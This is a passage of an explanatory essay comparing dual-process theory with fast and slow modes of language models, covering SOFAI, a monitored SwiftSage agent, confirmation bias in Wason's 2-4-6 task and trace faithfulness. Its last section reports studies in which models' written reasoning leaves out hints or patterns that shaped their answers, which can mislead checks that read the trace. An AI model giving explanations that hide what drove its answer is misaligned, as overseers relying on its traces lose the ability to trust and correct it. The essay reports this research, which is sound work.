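Aydin, Lakkaraju and colleagues describe in *SafeGenChat* how the module decides. It first makes a quick assessment, in which it considers the available resources and weighs the fast solver's confidence against the expected reward. It then makes a more careful comparison of the slow solver's expected benefit with the computation it requires. This is the net-gain rule again, with estimates based on a record of each solver's past performance. The record gives SOFAI an advantage over a system that uses confidence alone, because it can show that the slow solver is also poor at a certain kind of problem.

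Aydin and colleagues write that SOFAI consistently outperforms its individual solvers, and Rossi says that one or two rounds of feedback are often enough, but neither gives figures. In 2025 Vedant Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues tested a version that pairs a fast language model with a slower reasoning model on graph colouring and code debugging. With feedback, the fast model often matched or beat the reasoning model in less time. These tasks suit a monitor because a program can check whether a colouring breaks the rules or repaired code passes its tests, whereas the system would have to look up a birthday to check it.

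dos Santos and Oliveira (2026), in *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents*, measured what a monitor adds to a similar design. They started with SwiftSage, in which a fast model called Swift proposes actions and a slower one called Sage makes plans. Their tests used ScienceWorld, a text simulation of elementary science tasks. The monitor compared each action with the list of valid actions, repaired small mismatches and dropped whatever was still invalid. If the agent seemed stuck, the monitor could also call a critic model.

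| Version | Average score | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SwiftSage | 51.67 | 23.99 |
| With memory of earlier attempts | 53.83 | 26.94 |
| With the monitor | 64.33 | 41.33 |
| With both | 64.62 | 43.17 |

The monitor dropped about 20 actions per attempt and called the critic only about 1.4 times, so it mostly did simple checking. With both additions, the agent also used its slow mode less often, 14.1 times per attempt instead of 24.6. When dos Santos and Oliveira raised the limit on critic calls from three to six, the extra deliberation took more computing time and lowered the monitor-only version's score from 64.33 to 52.95, almost back to SwiftSage's original score.

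This is good evidence for putting a separate, reliable check between the fast answer and the user. It is weaker evidence about hallucination, because ScienceWorld supplies a list of valid actions and there is no such list of true statements.

### Imitation or engineering

Authors disagree about how literally to take the comparison with human thinking. Tran and colleagues present PRIME as a faithful imitation of human cognition. Brodsky writes that SOFAI's design "mirrors how people think", but in the same article Rossi says, "We are not trying to make AI more human." Dos Santos and Oliveira call the distinction between fast and slow thinking "an engineering abstraction rather than a claim of cognitive equivalence".

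Their position is easier to defend, partly because engineers don't agree on which component is System 1 and which is System 2. In SafeGenChat, a chatbot framework tried out on questions about HIV, System 1 is the language model and System 2 is a rule-based component that returns verified answers or declines to answer. Roitman's self-published *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they write one token at a time, and reserves the term System 1 for models that output a decision directly. PRIME's System 1 is a language model that writes subquestions and answers them, which many other researchers would call System 2.

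Evans and Stanovich's features also fit language models unevenly.

| Typical contrast in people | Fast and slow modes of a language model |
|---|---|
| Slow thinking needs working memory; fast thinking doesn't | Partial fit: a trace can hold intermediate results, but the fast mode also reads everything in its input |
| Fast is parallel, slow is serial | Poor fit: both modes write one token at a time |
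| Fast is more often biased, slow more often correct | Depends on the task: thinking corrected far more answers than it overturned on GSM8K, but barely more on Natural Questions |
| Fast thinking is largely independent of intelligence | Poor fit, if size stands in for intelligence: Qwen3's fast accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 25% to 61% between its 1.7B and 32B versions |

The comparison does not fail just because both modes often use the same network. Some theorists think that human slow thinking is also made of fast steps, with working memory carrying results from one to the next. The title *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* summarizes this idea, and it also fairly describes a reasoning model that reads its own trace.

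A setting that adjusts how long a model thinks fits dual-process theory less well. Evans and Stanovich distinguish types of thinking from "modes", such as careful or casual, which vary continuously within Type 2 (slow) thinking. By that standard, low and high effort are different modes of the same type of thinking.

The more serious gap is that long traces can fail to keep suppositions apart from beliefs. Evans and Stanovich consider keeping the two apart the defining skill of Type 2 thinking. For example, gpt-oss-20b raised a year for John Mylopoulos's fellowship only as a possibility, then stated it as fact.

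### Missing facts are not hasty intuitions

Anyone who can do the algebra can correct a wrong first answer about the price of the ball by thinking, because the puzzle gives all the information needed. A model that has never learned the year of Mylopoulos's fellowship can't work it out from the question, so it needs to abstain or search.

Some hallucinations resemble errors on the bat-and-ball problem. In TrapQA, for example, a description can lead the model to name the wrong scientist. Thinking can help with these errors. It can also help when a model fails to recall a fact it has stored, which is more like having a name on the tip of one's tongue.

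Looking something up can also prevent errors, but it may involve hardly any deliberation, as when a person checks a birthday in an encyclopedia. SafeGenChat's "slow" component draws on prepared answers, and fetching one may well take less computing than generating a reply with a language model. Their advantage is that somebody has verified them. When a study groups retrieval and longer reasoning together as "System 2", readers can't tell which of them reduced the errors.

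Samuel Bellini-Leite applies the theory to hallucination in *Dual Process Theory for Large Language Models* (2024). He treats step-by-step prompting and searches through several lines of reasoning as imitations of Type 2 thinking. He suggests borrowing more from psychology, such as research on executive functions (the abilities people use to control their thoughts and actions) and on thinking dispositions. These are proposals from a review rather than experimental results.

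Thinking dispositions may be the most promising part of the comparison. Evans and Stanovich separate the ability to reason from the tendency to use it well, which includes matching the strength of an opinion to the evidence. A larger thinking budget adds something like ability, while training that scores abstentions above wrong answers changes something more like a disposition. TruthRL uses this kind of training, and it greatly reduced false answers.

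### Language models on the psychologists' tasks

Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski published an early comparison in 2023. They gave OpenAI's models problems like the bat-and-ball puzzle, along with questions that contain a misleading detail. Up to GPT-3, larger models made more of the intuitive errors that people make. ChatGPT, with either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, mostly avoided them. It usually wrote out its reasoning, but it remained accurate when the researchers prevented this, so its fast answers had improved too and models can avoid these errors without written reasoning.

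A newer study is about how models test their own guesses. In Wason's 2-4-6 task from 1960, participants learn that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fit a hidden rule, and try to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule is any three increasing numbers. People who suspect "even numbers going up by two" tend to propose 8, 10, 12, which fits both their guess and the true rule, so they learn little. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would show the guess is wrong. Only six of the 29 participants got the rule right on their first announcement, and those six had proposed far more triples that contradicted their own guesses than the others had.

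Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, turned this into a game of up to 45 turns with many hidden rules. They tested eight language models, running three of them both with and without thinking. The last column below is calculated from their ratios of contradicting to confirming tests.

| Model | Thinking | Rule discovered (%) | Tests that contradicted the current guess (%) |
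|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 6 | 26 |
| | On | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-14B | Off | 23 | 42 |
| | On | 34 | 16 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 33 | 33 |
| | On | 41 | 12 |

Thinking helped all three models discover more rules, but a much smaller share of their tests could have contradicted their guesses. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that a reduction in confirmation bias doesn't explain the gains from thinking. The table supports the stronger claim that these models tested their guesses more one-sidedly when they thought for longer. Some of the difference could be accidental, because the models wrote only about eight tokens per turn without thinking, and some of their triples may have contradicted a guess by mistake.

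A confirming test can also be useful. If the true rule is narrower than the guess, a triple that fits the guess can break the rule and so disprove the guess. Jhaveri and colleagues used mostly broad rules, for which contradicting tests are more informative.

They also tried two remedies designed for people. For "think in opposites", they told the model to build a triple opposite to the last one in some respect. For "dual goal", they asked it to find two rules at once, the hidden one and its complement. The paper reports that such instructions raised discovery from 42% to 56% on average, but those figures match only the average for the six thinking configurations in its results. Across all eleven configurations, the average rises from about 32% to 39%. Without thinking, the dual-goal instruction lowered discovery from 19% to 13%, perhaps because the models had too little room to keep track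 of two rules.

Training can make the habit last. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own responses to the "opposites" instruction, then gave it olympiad-level mathematics problems and up to five more attempts whenever it was wrong. It eventually solved 60% of the AIME 2025 problems, up from 33% before training. The gains for the 32B model were too small to distinguish from chance. The test also relied on an outside signal that an answer was wrong, whereas a deployed system would have to detect its own errors.

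None of these tasks measures factual hallucination, but a model with a search tool faces a similar choice when it writes a query. If its first guess is that an engineer was born in Ribe, it can search for the engineer's name and "Ribe", or for the engineer's birthplace. The first query is more likely to return pages that seem to support the guess. Instructing the model to look for evidence against its guess might help, though Jhaveri and colleagues leave question answering and tool use to future work.

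### Whether a trace shows what produced the answer

Evans and Wason followed up their 1975 proposal with an experiment. They told different groups of participants that different solutions to the same reasoning problem were correct, and asked them to explain why. Participants tended to find reasons for whichever solution they were given, and were generally very confident in those reasons. A fluent explanation was therefore poor evidence of how a person had reached an answer.

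Reasoning traces raise the same doubt. In 2023 Miles Turpin, Julian Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, including when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models by adding hints to the prompts. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using it in about 25% of traces and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%.

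These experiments show that a trace can leave out something that influenced the answer, but not that traces have no effect. On a long calculation, a model may need the intermediate results it has written down, as GPT-5.5's chess results suggest. The trace's content matters less for recalling a single fact, since Gekhman and colleagues got most of the gain with filler text.

A system that uses a critique to decide when to escalate can miss errors if the model settled on an answer early and then wrote a justification for it. PRIME's Reflection Agent, for example, checks the written reasoning for gaps, and such a justification may have none. Checking the trace's factual statements against documents avoids part of this problem, because a false statement is worth catching whether or not it produced the answer.
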